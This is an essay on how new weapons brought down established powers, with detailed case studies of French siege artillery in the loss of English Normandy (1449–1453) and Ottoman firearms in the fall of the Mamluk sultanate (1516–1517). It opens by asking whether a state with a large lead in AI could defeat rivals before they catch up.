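# New military technologies and the fall of established powers: historical cases, what predicted the speed, and what they suggest about AI

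## How to measure the fall of a power to a new weapon

New weapons have sometimes brought down powers that had looked secure for generations. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks using tanks and aircraft linked by radio. Other powers have faced a new weapon without being weakened. When France began building seagoing ironclads (warships with iron armour) in the late 1850s, they threatened to make Britain's wooden battle fleet useless, but Britain built its own and kept its lead. Historians have long argued over why the results differ so much, and defence planners have used their arguments to guess what the next weapon might do. That weapon may be artificial intelligence, and the question is whether a state with a large enough lead in it could defeat its rivals before they caught up.

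How fast a power fell to a new weapon depends on how we define "fall" and "fast". A weapon can take a century to mature and then decide a war within months. A country can also survive as a country after losing a war badly.

### Four outcomes

An established power, or incumbent, is a state or regime that was militarily dominant or secure in its region before an opponent used the new weapon effectively against it. The worst outcome for an incumbent is destruction, in which a conqueror takes its territory and the state ceases to exist, as happened to Granada, the last Muslim state in Spain, in 1492. In a milder case, the regime falls but the country survives under new rulers. An incumbent may also keep its independence and government but lose its leading position, so that its neighbours no longer defer to it. Or it may adapt by copying the weapon or countering it, and keep its position.

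Some cases are hard to classify. France lost its regime and most of its independence in 1940 but was a sovereign state again within five years. The classification also depends on which unit we call the established power. English rule in Normandy collapsed in the mid-fifteenth century, but the kingdom of England survived, so the campaign counts as a destruction if the unit is English Normandy and as a setback if it is England.

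A power can also buy the new weapon without adapting to it. Kuo (2021) argues that a military service whose commitments grow while its resources shrink is prone to cut older capabilities to make room for a new one before anyone has good grounds for believing it works, and then to enter the next war good at neither.

### Three measures of time

Preparation time runs from a weapon's first appearance in war to the point where it changes outcomes. Defeat time runs from the opening of the decisive campaign to the established power's loss of independence, regime or leading position. Catch-up time is how long a rival needs to field the same capability, or a counter to it, in useful numbers.

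Preparation time, defeat time and catch-up time can differ widely. Suppose that rockets first appear in a border war and have little military effect for sixty years (preparation time). Then a coastal kingdom learns to fire them in massed salvos from wagons, invades its inland neighbour, and takes the capital in five months (defeat time). A third state hires some of the kingdom's gunners and has its own rocket regiments three years later (catch-up time). A historian of rocketry would call this a slow change, but the inland neighbour was defeated before it could match the rockets, which might have taken it three years too.

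For the power under attack, the most important comparison is between defeat time and catch-up time. The same gap can be fatal or harmless, depending on whether anyone attacks while it is open. The strategy analyst Andrew Krepinevich gives an example of each in *Cavalry to Computer*, an essay he wrote for The National Interest in the years after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first battleship armed throughout with big guns. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval build-up, worried about the years until 1910, when German construction could offset part of the British advantage. No war came in those years, and the gap closed. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all caught up with Germany's methods of tank warfare within a few years of 1940. France would have needed about as long, but Germany defeated it first. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation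 on the Global Stage*, describes "catch-up" as a central element of military affairs for millennia. Krepinevich believes that leads have become shorter over time, but that is a separate question.

None of the three measures is exact. Defeat time can only be measured in hindsight, because nobody knows which campaign was decisive until it is over. Preparation time is even less exact, because it ends when a weapon "changes outcomes", and historians disagree about when that was. Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War*, holds that European cannon developed gradually for about a century, improved very quickly between 1410 and 1430, and by about 1430 had given besiegers the advantage that defenders used to hold. On that account, their preparation time was roughly a hundred years. But Rogers also quotes scholars who deny that cannon changed the balance between besieger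 and fortress at all, which would mean that their preparation time never ended.

### The idea of a military revolution

Many of the arguments about new weapons rest on the idea of a military revolution, a large rise in military effectiveness that comes when armed forces combine new technology with new methods of fighting and organization. The historian Michael Roberts brought the term into general use with a lecture in Belfast in 1955. He placed the revolution in Europe between 1560 and 1660 and argued that each change led to the next. Dutch and Swedish commanders replaced large squares of pikemen with thinner lines of musketeers firing salvos. This way of fighting required long and expensive drill, so governments had good reason to keep trained soldiers on after a campaign. Trained standing armies made bolder strategies possible, with several forces moving at once, and these strategies required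 far more men. The larger armies then burdened the whole of society through taxes, supply and administration. *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?*, by Black, summarizes the thesis as the claim that modern warfare made the modern state both possible and necessary.

Firearms come first in this chain of causes, but most of the later steps involve drill, money and government. Geoffrey Parker's *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660* (1976) put even more weight on causes other than firearms. Parker noted that armies had grown well before the reforms that Roberts thought had caused the growth. The Emperor Charles V besieged Metz in 1552 with 55,000 men. Spain's army in the Netherlands numbered 86,000 in 1574, when Maurice of Nassau, the chief Dutch reformer, was six years old. Parker's own explanation began with a new kind of fortress built to withstand cannon, which took enormous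 numbers of men to surround and starve out. But armies could grow only as fast as states learned to administer and pay for them. The Dutch Republic, which did this best, could in an emergency borrow a million florins at 3 percent in two days. Parker changed the dates and the causes but kept the basic thesis that the scale of war had changed enormously, with wide consequences.

In a 1988 book, Parker extended the idea of a military revolution to the sea and to the rest of the world. *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (Parker 2022) restates the claim that heavy artillery, artillery fortresses, sailing warships and massed musket fire were essential to western Europe's expansion. It reports that the region's states could claim less than a tenth of the world's habitable land in 1500 and just over a third by 1775. This part of the thesis bears most directly on the fall of established powers,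 and it is also the most heavily criticized. *Myths of military revolution* objects that the features that defined the revolution inside Europe were missing from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. It attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to the Europeans' habit of deferring to non-Western states that were too strong to fight.

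Critics also objected to the word "revolution", because few revolutions last as long as Roberts's, which took a century, or Parker's, which on some readings took three. Rogers agrees with them. He argues that a revolution, in ordinary historical use, is a single reversal that fits within one long human lifetime, and that Europe went through at least four between 1300 and 1800: the rise of infantry over mounted knights, the rise of siege artillery, the new fortresses, and then the changes that Roberts described. Rogers describes the whole sequence as "punctuated equilibrium", a model from evolutionary biology in which long stretches of little change alternate with short bursts. Parker has since adopted the model, with bursts in the 1430s, 1520s, 1540s and 1590s.

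Krepinevich's essay turned this historians' debate into something planners could use. It counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century and breaks each into four elements:

- technological change, such as the internal combustion engine;
- systems development, the building of that technology into weapons like the tank;
- operational innovation, meaning new methods of fighting with them;
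- organizational adaptation, meaning new kinds of units and command, such as the panzer division.

All four elements are necessary, and when they come together, fighting power often increases tenfold or more. Krepinevich adds that in most of his cases, all the major armies acquired the new technology fairly quickly, and those that fell behind usually did so because of their methods and organization.

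Krepinevich also answers the complaint that these changes were too slow to be called revolutions. He argues that the revolutionary part is the recognition, within a fairly brief period, that the character of war has changed, however long the change itself took. This is a reasonable defence of the word, but it makes the revolution depend on when commanders recognise the change rather than when it happens on the battlefield, and they can be very late to notice. By his own account, generals in the American Civil War needed years to see what rifled guns had done to the tactics they had learned.

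The historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray proposed a different test, which asks whether an officer moved forward in time would understand what he saw. They suggest that a battalion commander from 1914 would have been lost on the battlefields of 1918, while one from 1918 could have followed the ideas behind the fighting of 1940 or even 1991. Parker applies the test to earlier wars and concludes that the commanders at the 1632 battle of Lützen would have understood the Western Front of 1914 with little difficulty. Nobody can run the experiment, and another historian might judge that those commanders would have understood less.

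The four elements are more useful than the label "revolution" for measuring the fall of a power. Calling a change a revolution implies that it was large and perhaps sudden, but doesn't indicate how long it took to defeat a power. A new way of fighting can take a century to develop and then end a state in months, or develop within a decade and end no states.

### Candidate predictors

Several things might explain why one power fell quickly, another slowly and a third not at all:

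- the size of the advantage, or how much more a force with the weapon can do than a force without it;
- access, or whether the threatened power can buy, copy or capture the weapon;
- cost, measured against what the state can raise;
- the need to reorganize, or how far an army must change its units, training and command to use the weapon well;
- political unity, or whether rulers, provinces and subjects hold together under attack;
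- distance and depth, or how far the attacker must come and how much ground the defender can afford to lose;
- warning, or the time between the first sign of the weapon and the main attack;
- the attacker's aims, which may be conquest, a change of ruler, or only a treaty.

Cost and the need to reorganize also make up what the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls adoption capacity in his theory of how military innovations spread.

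### Why the survivors matter

Choosing among these predictors requires comparing the powers that fell with those that survived the same weapons, because features shared by the famous collapses may be just as common among the survivors. Suppose that ten powers fell quickly to new weapons and that all ten were politically divided. If most of the powers that survived those weapons were equally divided, division would not explain the quick collapses.

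Political scientists use the term "selecting on the dependent variable" for choosing cases because they show the result one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, points out that a researcher who does this learns what the chosen cases share, but not whether other cases share it too. In her main example, scholars who studied the fast-growing economies of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico noticed that all five governments kept tight control over labour, and inferred that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries on a four-point scale of repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. The relationship did not hold across the whole set. The trend line sloped slightly the other way, and repression accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth. Geddes does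 not take this to refute the theory, since a fuller analysis with other variables might revive it, but the five successes alone could not establish it.

Her data also show a less obvious bias, which comes from choosing cases by region. Among East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to account for more than half of the variation in growth. These countries were not picked for their growth, but the region had grown unusually fast, so choosing by region came close to choosing by result. The study of weapons carries a similar risk. Siege guns and tanks are famous because they helped to win wars, so a list of famous weapons is already partly a list of successes. The abstract of a 2020 conference paper, *All the Ships that Never Sank*, claims that severe selection bias undermines the whole literature on military innovation. One reason to take this claim seriously, according to Kuo, is that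 scholars study innovation mainly for its promise to make forces more effective, so they give less attention to innovations that weakened their owners.

The article *Insights and Pitfalls* argues that selection bias should concern researchers who work on a few cases, even if they do not care whether their findings generalize. This applies to a historian who wants to explain only the fall of France. Saying that France fell because its army was slow to reorganize implies something about what would have happened to a quicker army, and the evidence for that has to come from outside the French case.

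Waldner and Smith show in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that even datasets covering all countries can mislead when the factor under study affects which countries survive to be counted. This is close to the norm with weapons. A state destroyed by an early cannon or musket army never faces the next weapon, and the states that remain may be unusually good at adapting.

The most practical remedy is to compare a power that fell with one that met the same weapon and did not fall. Severini and Biddle (2026) offer a small-scale model, using two night battles between the American and Japanese navies in the Solomon Islands. At Savo Island in August 1942, the Allies had radar, which the Japanese lacked, and almost twice the tonnage, but they lost four heavy cruisers and sank no ships. At Cape Saint George in November 1943, the Americans again had radar and the heavier force, though by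 a smaller margin, and they sank three of five Japanese destroyers without losing a ship. Technology had hardly changed between the battles. Severini and Biddle argue that the results differed because training, organization and commanders' decisions had changed. At Savo Island, they say, the Allied chain of command was splintered, the ships were too far apart to support one another, and the crews did not yet know how to use their radar. The contrast fits Krepinevich's claim that new equipment is not sufficient by itself.

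No two states are perfectly matched. China and Japan both faced Western steam warships in the nineteenth century, but they differed in size, government and much else. If two powers face the same weapon and only one falls, the weapon alone cannot explain why. Working out which other differences mattered is much harder, because with eight candidate predictors and only about as many well-documented episodes, more than one explanation will often fit.

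## French siege guns and the fall of English Normandy, 1449–1453

Henry V of England conquered Normandy between 1417 and 1419, late in the Hundred Years War, and the English held the duchy for thirty years. Charles VII of France went to war for it on 31 July 1449 and took the last English stronghold there on 12 August 1450. Charles had a powerful train of siege guns, but Europeans had been firing guns at towns for well over a century by then, mostly with poor results.

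### Weak guns and long sieges

Guns first appear in European records in the 1320s. McGaha's *Cannon and Fortresses in Early Modern Europe* treats a Florentine order of 1326 for brass cannon and iron balls as the first unequivocal description of a gun. Rogers is more doubtful, because a court later sentenced the document's discoverer to ten years in prison for stealing old papers and altering them to raise their price. The dating depends little on this document, since an English manuscript of 1326–27 contains a painting of a gun.

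At Berwick in 1333 the English fired stone balls into the town and knocked down houses and churches, but the Scots held out until their food ran low. Rogers considers this siege typical of the whole fourteenth century. Guns worked alongside catapults, hit buildings rather than walls, and did little to shorten a siege. They spread anyway, partly because they were cheap. In 1353 a small gun cost 13s 4d, a fifth as much as a springald (a large mounted crossbow), although the powder was expensive.

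Guns also grew larger, and in 1409 the duke of Burgundy bought two that threw stones of 700 pounds and more. But early cannon often burst, because cast iron contained air pockets and cracks and the welds in wrought iron were often imperfect. According to Cabinet's *Firearms*, a bursting cannon killed King James II of Scotland as late as 1460, when he stood too close to it at a siege. English guns flattened a good part of the walls of Berwick in 1405, but those walls were already falling down, and on the side under attack they were so thin that a man inside could take the hand of a man outside.

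The sieges of the 1410s and early 1420s were therefore long, and most ended when hunger forced the defenders to surrender. Rouen held out against Henry V for nearly six months. Château Gaillard also held out for six months, until the ropes the garrison used to draw drinking water wore out.

### What changed between 1400 and 1430

Rogers dates the decisive improvements to these thirty years. The most important was probably the longer barrel. In 1400 the barrel of a large bombard, a heavy gun that fired stone balls, was only 1 to 1.5 times as long as the ball was wide. By 1430 the ratio was at least three to one. In a longer barrel the expanding gas pushes on the ball for longer, so the ball leaves faster. Its energy rises with the square of its speed, so a ball that leaves 50% faster hits with 2.25 times the energy. Longer barrels were also more accurate, so gunners could hit the same stretch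 of wall repeatedly.

Longer barrels also let gunners fire more often. A long barrel could tolerate some gas leaking around the ball, so gunners did not have to seal it with mud. With a short barrel, they filled three fifths of the powder chamber, left one fifth empty and drove a soft wooden plug into the rest. Then they wedged the ball, packed wet mud and straw around it, and waited for the mud to dry. After the shot they waited again while the gun cooled. One gunner who fired three times in a day, and hit a different target each time, had to make a pilgrimage from Metz to Rome because people thought he was in league with the devil. Three shots was probably not the real limit, since Rogers finds a few records which suggest that six to eight were possible.

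Smiths needed a new method to make long barrels for the largest guns. They had made big iron barrels by bending a plate into a cylinder or winding a band into a coil, but neither method worked beyond a certain size. Probably shortly before 1420, they began to set long iron staves around a cylindrical core and hammer white-hot hoops down over them, as a cooper makes a cask. The hoops shrank as they cooled and gripped the staves.

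Seven large guns of this kind, made for the earl of Salisbury in 1428, took 35,150 pounds of iron. Ironworkers had meanwhile begun to add limestone when they smelted ore. Calcium from the limestone replaced iron in the slag, the waste that runs off, so the same ore yielded more metal. Cheaper iron and more experienced smiths cut the price per pound of cannon by about a third.

Gunpowder also improved. It is a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal, and when makers sifted these together dry, the ingredients tended to separate again in transport. By 1420 almost everyone used "corned" powder, which was mixed wet and dried into grains. The grains kept their proportions, and flame could travel through the gaps between them, so the charge turned to gas much faster. Gunners of the time estimated that corned powder was one and a half to three times as powerful. The price of powder had already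 halved in the last decades of the fourteenth century, according to Peifer in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*.

Stronger powder was also more likely to burst the gun. Rogers thinks this explains why recipes of the 1410s moved away from the ideal proportions and used less saltpetre. Chemistry World's *Blasts from the past* reports on a study that compared more than twenty recipes from 1338 to 1449 and test-fired several of the powders in a replica cannon. The researchers suggest that gunners first adjusted the mix for safety and later, as guns grew, for power. Some other specialists think that different mixes simply suited different sizes of gun.

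### The siege record

From the middle of the 1420s, chroniclers begin to describe garrisons that surrendered because guns had wrecked their defences. At Sainte-Suzanne in Maine, the earl of Salisbury's nine large bombards fired day and night and beat down the town walls. The change was uneven, though, and some strong places still held out for months in the 1430s. These are some of the sieges that Rogers uses:

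| Place and date | Besieger | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouen, 1418–19 | English | nearly 6 months | hunger |
| Cherbourg, 1418 | English | 7 months | hunger |
| Guise, 1424–25 | English | about 13 months | hunger |
| Choisy, 1430 | Burgundian | a few days | damage to the castle walls |
| Lagny-sur-Marne, 1432 | English | over 5 months | not stated |
| Harfleur, 1440 | English | over 3 months | surrender |
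| Harfleur, 1449 | French | 17 days | bombardment, then terms |
| Bayeux, 1450 | French | 16 days | bombardment |
| Blaye, 1451 | French | 5 days | bombardment |

Harfleur is the best comparison, because it held out for over three months against the English in 1440 but only seventeen days against the French in 1449. The first figure is uncertain, as one modern account puts it at just under three months and the chroniclers generally imply six. The difference is large on any of these figures, but better technology alone can't explain it, since longer barrels, hooped staves and corned powder were all available before 1440. Much of the difference came from the attackers' wealth. The English had a weak siege train in 1440, while Charles VII brought sixteen large bombards in 1449.

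The long sieges of Henry V's time are also hard to interpret. In *Guns and Goddams*, a study of English Normandy, Anne Curry suggests that Henry avoided heavy bombardment after 1415 because his guns had wrecked Harfleur and the English then had to pay to rebuild its defences. Curry finds little evidence of heavy bombardment at Rouen, whereas Rogers quotes a chronicle's account of many large English bombards battering the town severely. If Curry is right, some of those sieges were long because the besieger wanted the walls intact, so they are weaker evidence of what guns could do.

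These sieges are also not a random sample. Rogers began a database of the war's sieges with four cadets in 2018. West Point's *Medieval Sieges Project*, which describes the database, acknowledges that historians had argued for a gunpowder revolution in siege warfare without first establishing how long the average siege lasted or how often sieges failed.

### The loss of Normandy and Gascony

In March 1449 the English broke their 1444 truce with France by seizing Fougères, on the Breton border, and the duke of Brittany joined Charles VII in the war that followed. Rouen, the capital of Normandy, fell that autumn. In April 1450 the French and Bretons destroyed an English relief army of about 4,000 men at Formigny. Caen surrendered on 1 July after a siege of less than four weeks. Cherbourg, which had resisted for seven months in 1418, surrendered after about five weeks.

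Gascony, England's territory in the south-west, fell in 1451 even though its inhabitants had long favoured the English. An English army recovered Bordeaux the next year, but the French retook the region in 1453 after their guns helped win the battle of Castillon. Cabinet's *The end of the Hundred Years' War, 1453* records that England then held only Calais in France. The Ottomans used heavy guns to take Constantinople the same year, and *The late fifteenth century, I* (2023) describes the middle of the century as a time when attack seemed unusually dominant.

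On Rogers's dates, guns took about a century to become powerful enough to break most walls (the preparation time), and they could do so by the 1430s. The French took Normandy in just over a year (the defeat time), but the English held it until 1450. Something besides the guns must have changed in the nearly twenty years between.

### Guns, money and townspeople

A contemporary English list names a hundred strongpoints that the French took in 1450. Rogers acknowledges in a note that most of them never faced a siege and surrendered because resistance looked hopeless. Ayton and Price argue in *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* that this shows how powerful the guns had become, since the threat of bombardment alone could bring about a surrender. One French chronicler insisted that Charles's army could have stormed any of the places that surrendered.

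Curry is not convinced that artillery explains how quickly English Normandy fell. She agrees that the guns of 1449 were stronger than those of 1417, but points out that Henry V had also taken many places by preparing to attack them. Charles's army was at least as large as Henry's. Henry had taken the same duchy in about two years with much weaker guns, so better guns saved Charles perhaps a year, if they saved him any time at all.

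Much of her evidence concerns English weakness. After the truce of 1444, the English cut their garrisons to no more than 2,500 men, which put perhaps 2,000 out of work. Some of these soldiers lived off the land and turned the local population against the English. English taxpayers had paid exceptionally heavy taxes under Henry V, but Parliament was reluctant to grant more in the 1430s and 1440s. The relief army of March 1450 was 60 men-at-arms and 400 archers short when it sailed. England had also lost its main ally in 1435, when the duke of Burgundy changed sides.

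The English also had guns, but rarely where they needed them. In 1427 an attempt to recover Montargis stalled because many cannon had broken in earlier sieges and others were scattered among different towns. When the duke of York agreed to a second term in command in 1440, he demanded six great guns, saying that Normandy had almost none. Powder was so scarce in 1449 that a priest of Cherbourg spent eleven weeks looking for it. Most of the gunners were foreigners, and Curry finds little sign that anyone made guns in the duchy.

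Townspeople had their own reasons to end a siege early. Rouen had starved for nearly six months in 1418–19, but it saw no real siege in 1449 because its people forced the English to surrender. Mantes gave in to avoid damage to walls that its townspeople had paid for. The guns did affect that decision, since the walls were at risk only if the French could break them. But the decision also depended on how the townspeople felt about their rulers.

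Charles had meanwhile rebuilt his army. In 1445 he set up permanent companies of paid troops, and a few years later a force of part-time archers, the *francs archers*. Curry sees many English features in the reforms, including the mixing of archers with men-at-arms and the use of garrison troops in the field. She suspects some of the men came from the English side too, since many Frenchmen had served in the English garrisons and the English were dismissing troops just as Charles was recruiting.

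She concludes that states with money and political support produce military revolutions, and that the weapons come second. This fits the dates better than a purely technical explanation, because French money and organization improved in the 1440s, after the main advances in gun design. But it doesn't refute Rogers's evidence, since Harfleur and Bayeux did resist and each lasted about two weeks. The most plausible account is that there were few serious sieges because of English weakness and local hostility, and that artillery shortened the ones that took place.

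### Italy in 1494 and the new fortresses

Between the 1450s and the 1470s, gunmakers turned to smaller bronze guns on two-wheeled carriages. They added trunnions, side pivots that let the crew tilt the barrel, and replaced stone balls with iron ones. Charles VIII of France took a train of these guns into Italy in 1494. The Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini wrote that the guns did in a few hours what used to take days in Italy. He thought a ruler could hardly lose his state when sieges were slow, but that now "whenever the open country was lost, the state was lost with it."

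The rest of Charles's army was more traditional. Peifer notes that armoured horsemen made up between half and two thirds of it, so the French had gained the advantage in sieges without remaking their whole force. This did not give them lasting control. Charles entered Naples in February 1495 and left within months, after a league formed against him.

Italians responded to siege guns with the *trace italienne*, the kind of fortress with which Parker begins his explanation of larger armies. Medieval builders had made walls tall to defeat ladders, but a tall wall is an easy target for guns, and its rubble can fill the ditch and give attackers a ramp. The new walls were low, sloped and very thick, and stood in a wide ditch that hid much of them from the besieger's guns. Angular platforms called bastions projected from the walls, and guns on each bastion could fire along the face of the next,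 so attackers had no blind spot to shelter in, as they had at the foot of a round tower. Outworks beyond the ditch added crossfire. According to Peifer, such a fortress was practically impossible to storm, so besiegers had to starve out the defenders or build slow, elaborate siege works.

The first of these designs appeared in Italy early in the sixteenth century, and Rogers places their full development between the 1520s and the 1540s. Ayton and Price date the period when fortifications were highly vulnerable to guns to about 1450 to 1530. Pitched battles were exceptionally common in those years, since a defender who could not trust his walls had to fight in the field. Afterwards, wars again became series of sieges that could last for years.

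An effective defense against siege guns came much too late to save English Normandy. The English there had built some outworks against artillery and mounted guns on towers, but they had about forty-five places to garrison and depended on local taxes to pay for the work. England itself stayed lightly fortified through the sixteenth century. The sea protected it, and the French siege train used to retake Normandy never threatened London.

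### Who could afford guns and forts

Early in the fourteenth century the French writer Pierre Dubois observed that taking a castle could cost a king more than the conquest was worth. Local lords could therefore defy him fairly safely. Rogers argues that siege guns reversed this calculation, because a large state could afford a siege train, while its smaller neighbours and subjects generally could not. By 1442 the French crown was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, arrows, lances and similar equipment.

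Guns had become cheaper by weight, but a siege train also required powder, carts, oxen, carpenters, gunners and an armed escort. In 1430 the English master of the ordnance received over £2,200 to make purchases for a single expedition. That sum would have paid a thousand archers the usual sixpence a day for nearly three months.

Rogers describes the result as a cycle in which a king with guns subdued rebellious regions or took land from weaker neighbours, taxed those territories, and spent the money on more guns and soldiers. He cites an estimate that western European governments' tax revenue per head doubled in real terms between 1450 and 1500. In Spain, Ferdinand and Isabella used about 180 guns to conquer Granada, but the conquest took from 1482 to 1492, ten times as long as Charles VII needed for Normandy.

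Strong governments also helped make artillery effective. Peifer points out that rulers had begun to pay for standing forces before guns transformed war, and that in Germany and Italy self-governing cities were the first to acquire cannon, for their own defence. Curry goes further, arguing that artillery was useful only where government was already strong. Rogers's cycle is compatible with most of these objections if it started with states that were already fairly rich.

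The new fortresses raised costs for both sides, because defenders had to build and garrison them and attackers had to keep large armies in place for months. Spain was supporting an estimated 200,000 soldiers in the 1590s, and it suspended payment on its debts six times between 1575 and 1653. Ayton and Price argue that most governments paid for these wars by taking control of taxation away from representative assemblies. The Dutch Republic, and England after the 1690s, paid without doing so.

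## Ottoman firearms and the end of the Mamluk sultanate, 1516–1517

The French had used guns mainly against walls in Normandy. Two generations later, the Ottoman Empire used them in open battle to destroy the Mamluk sultanate, which had ruled Egypt and Syria since 1250. The Ottoman sultan, Selim I, defeated the main Mamluk army at Marj Dabiq, north of Aleppo, on 24 August 1516, and the army defending Cairo at Raydaniyya on 22 January 1517. He hanged the last Mamluk sultan in April, which makes the defeat time less than eight months.

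A mamluk was a soldier bought as a slave, usually from north of the Black Sea or the Caucasus, and trained for years to ride and to shoot a bow. Men who had begun as slave soldiers held the sultanate's high commands and usually its throne. Mamluk cavalry had beaten the Mongols and the Crusaders in the thirteenth century. The Mamluks also owned hundreds of guns and had used cannon for about as long as the Ottomans had, contrary to the common explanation that they fell because they were too proud of their horsemanship to use guns.

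### The wagon fort

Early handguns took so long to reload that cavalry could ride down the men who used them. The Ottomans solved this problem with the wagon fort. *The Role of Military Technology and Firearms* (Fuess, 2020) traces its spread from central Europe to Asia. In the 1420s the Hussites, Czech rebels against the king of Hungary, chained wagons together into a movable wall and fought from behind it. The Hungarians copied them and nearly won a war against the Ottomans in 1443–44. The Ottomans had a wagon fort too by 1448, so they took about five years to catch up.

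The Ottomans placed chained wagons carrying cannon at the centre of their battle line, with the Janissaries behind them. Cavalry on both wings tried to drive the enemy towards the guns. The Janissaries were infantry whom the state took as boys from Christian households and increasingly armed with handguns. Their number grew from about 5,000 in the mid-fifteenth century to about 10,000 at the start of the sixteenth.

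The Ottomans apparently first used cannon in 1378, seventy years before they had a wagon fort. Fuess dates the first Mamluk cannon to a siege in 1342, although other historians prefer dates between the 1360s and 1390. On any of these dates, the Ottomans did not have cannon long before the Mamluks. Their advantage was that they had worked out how to use guns in the field and had a standing infantry to do it, which Krepinevich calls operational innovation and organizational adaptation.

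### Marj Dabiq and Raydaniyya

Selim may not have set out to conquer Egypt. *Yavuz Sultan Selim Dünyayı Değiştiren Bir Hükümdar mı?* (Emecen 2024) argues that his target in 1516 was the Safavid dynasty of Iran, which he had already beaten once. The Mamluk sultan, Qansuh al-Ghawri, was alarmed by fighting near his border. He marched into Syria and refused to let Ottoman troops through. The Ottoman chroniclers who describe a planned conquest of Egypt wrote after it had succeeded.

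*Osmanlı Zaferlerinin İtici Unsuru Olarak Askeri İstihbaratın Önemi* (Çavdaroğlu and Erdoğan, 2022), a study of Ottoman military intelligence, gives the fullest modern reconstruction of the battle of Marj Dabiq. Al-Ghawri planned to break the Ottoman left wing and then capture or kill Selim in his tent. The first Mamluk charge broke up when about 150 chained Ottoman guns fired together. Al-Ghawri then attacked the weak Ottoman right, but Janissaries with handguns began to advance on his camp. He called his cavalry back to protect it, and the Ottoman gunners fired on the horsemen as they withdrew.

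The Cairo chronicler Ibn Iyas thought the battle was closer than that. In his account, the Mamluk veterans killed thousands of men and captured some guns, and Selim considered retreating. Then a rumour spread that al-Ghawri was holding back his own recruits and leaving the veterans to die. Khayr Bey, the governor of Aleppo and commander of the Mamluk left, led his men off the field. The sultan collapsed and died, perhaps of a stroke, although accounts differ.

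The figures for the battle of Marj Dabiq are unreliable. Çavdaroğlu and Erdoğan write that al-Ghawri left Cairo with 20,000 men, but they also mention an Ottoman intelligence report that gave a figure of 50,000. Some estimates put his army at the battle as high as 80,000, against about 60,000 Ottomans. Estimates of the dead range from 7,000 to 65,000 for the Mamluks and from 10,000 to 25,000 for the Ottomans.

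The number of Ottoman guns is just as uncertain. Fuess gives 300 wagons with cannon. The historian Ibn Tulun, who watched Selim's army enter Damascus that autumn, counted only 30 wagons and 20 "fortresses on wheels". A Venetian consul reported that the Mamluks had brought 25 to 30 cannon from Egypt. The Ottomans probably had more guns on any of these counts, but their advantage could have been anywhere between about two to one and more than ten to one.

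Syria fell with little further fighting. Aleppo, Hama, Homs and Damascus surrendered while the surviving emirs (the senior Mamluk officers) argued over who should be sultan. Tuman Bay, whom al-Ghawri had left in charge of Cairo, took the throne in October. On 25 December an Ottoman force destroyed the army he had sent to Khan Yunus, near Gaza. The Mamluk commander, Janbirdi al-Ghazali, reached Cairo with only a handful of men, according to course notes from Ankara University.

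Having learned from Marj Dabiq, Tuman Bay assembled 100 wagons and cannon at Raydaniyya, outside Cairo, dug trenches and hid his heavy guns under the sand. A captured spy put the Mamluk cavalry at about 30,000. Tuman Bay wanted them to lure the Ottomans in front of the guns, but Selim knew the plan from spies and prisoners. One chronicler adds that Janbirdi al-Ghazali betrayed it. Selim sent part of his army to make false attacks and led the rest around the Muqattam hills, out of range, to strike the Mamluk right. Tuman Bay tried to turn his guns, but they were too heavy and too deeply buried. He charged the Ottoman command tent with his guard and killed the grand vizier, Sinan Pasha, whom he mistook for Selim.

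The Mamluks had roughly the right equipment within five months of their first defeat, but they didn't have time to learn how to move it. Çavdaroğlu and Erdoğan attribute the Ottoman victory at Raydaniyya more to military intelligence than to guns, and their account of the battle supports this view.

### Did the Mamluks reject firearms?

Ayalon (1956), in *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom*, makes the classic argument that the Mamluk cavalry rejected handguns to protect their status. Nobody could load a handgun on horseback, so using one meant fighting on foot. A mamluk's rank rested on his horsemanship, and he would have lost that rank by dismounting. The cavalry therefore left guns to men of low status, and treated those men as rivals when a sultan favoured them.

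An incident from 1498 fits this argument well. The young sultan al-Nasir Muhammad had a unit of 500 black slaves armed with guns, which had helped him defeat two rebellions. He allowed their commander, Faraj Allah, to wear clothes reserved for the Mamluk elite and to marry a white Circassian slave. The mamluks attacked the unit and killed Faraj Allah and fifty of his men, losing only two. The sultan then promised to sell the rest of the unit. Çavdaroğlu and Erdoğan add that an earlier gun unit had broken up after hostile rulings by religious scholars. They also describe a letter in which a Mamluk emir accused Selim of using an infidel weapon and challenged him to fight on horseback, but the letter comes from a much later Ottoman chronicle.

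Other evidence shows that the sultans worked hard to get guns. In 1490, during an earlier war with the Ottomans, the sultan Qaytbay sent infantry with handguns to the front. Al-Ghawri sent 500 black slaves with guns to western Arabia in 1503 and later formed another gun unit from Turkmens, Persians, sailors and the sons of mamluks. He imported copper and timber from the Ottomans for use against the Portuguese. When an official claimed to have found copper near Aqaba in 1509, the sultan had the stones melted down and got almost nothing. Ayalon's book covers the cannon casting and the new units, and his critics disagree with him mainly about how to interpret them.

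Fuess makes two objections to Ayalon. The first is that no cavalry anywhere fired guns from horseback at the beginning of the sixteenth century, so the mamluks' refusal to do so was sensible. Giving a man who had trained for years with the bow a weapon that anyone could learn in a week would have wasted his training. The second is that the Mamluks could not get enough guns. Most of the region's timber, iron and copper lay to the north, much of it under Ottoman control, and Venice promised artillery that it never sent.

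The bow was also still a good weapon. The essay *Mounted Archery and Firearms* points out that Ayalon credited Ottoman guns with the victory without examining the technology of guns or mounted archery. By Fuess's figures, a professional archer could shoot six arrows a minute, more accurately than a gunman, who could fire at most once a minute. If 5,000 mamluks had faced 10,000 Janissaries, they could in theory have shot 30,000 arrows in the first minute against 10,000 bullets. This calculation leaves out the cannon, and bullets pierced metal better than arrows, but the handgun's greatest advantage was probably that it made soldiers easy to replace.

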